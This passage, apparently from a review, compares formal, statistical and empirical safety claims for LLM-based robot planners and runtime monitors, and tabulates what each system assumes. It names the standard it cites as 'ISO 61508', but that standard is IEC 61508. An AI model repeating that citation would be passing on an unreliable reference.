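The claims in these papers are narrower than they may sound, because each depends on inputs that the system doesn't check:

| System | What the claim covers | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip (Yang and colleagues) | No run entered a state that the expert-checked formulas forbid | Correct formulas, propositions and predictions, and no mechanical failure on the real robot |
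| SELP (Wu and colleagues) | Each accepted action leaves a way to satisfy the formula that won the vote | The vote was right, and each action does what its name implies |
| RoboGuard (Ravichandran and colleagues) | The result satisfies the rules that its model generated | The rules are adequate and the map is accurate |
| ConformalNL2LTL (Sundarsingh and colleagues) | At least a chosen share of translations are correct | New instructions resemble the earlier ones, and the user answers correctly |
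| SCP-NL2TL (Wang and colleagues) | At most a chosen share of instructions lead to an accepted wrong formula, on average | New instructions resemble the earlier ones |
| SENTINEL (Zhan and colleagues) | Violations in the runs it sampled, with no formal guarantee | The experts' formulas and the simulator's propositions are correct |

Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, which hold within a model of the world, from statistical claims about failure rates and from empirical results on particular tests. Safety Chip, SELP and RoboGuard make formal claims about enforcement. The claims for the two translators that signal uncertainty are statistical. A formal guarantee about enforcement doesn't make the translation more reliable, and the robot can still misperceive its surroundings even when the translation is reliable.

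Errors in the formula and errors in the propositions can add up. If the formula is wrong for 2% of tasks and an important proposition is wrong for another 5%, the robot could break the intended rule in up to 7% of tasks, even though the monitor always works correctly.

Yang and colleagues had industrial robots in mind, and they cite ISO 61508, a standard for the safety of electronic control systems. They say their approach could in principle help a system meet the standard, but that meeting it is beyond the scope of their work. A manufacturer would also have to show that the sensors, the predictions and the robot's hardware are reliable.
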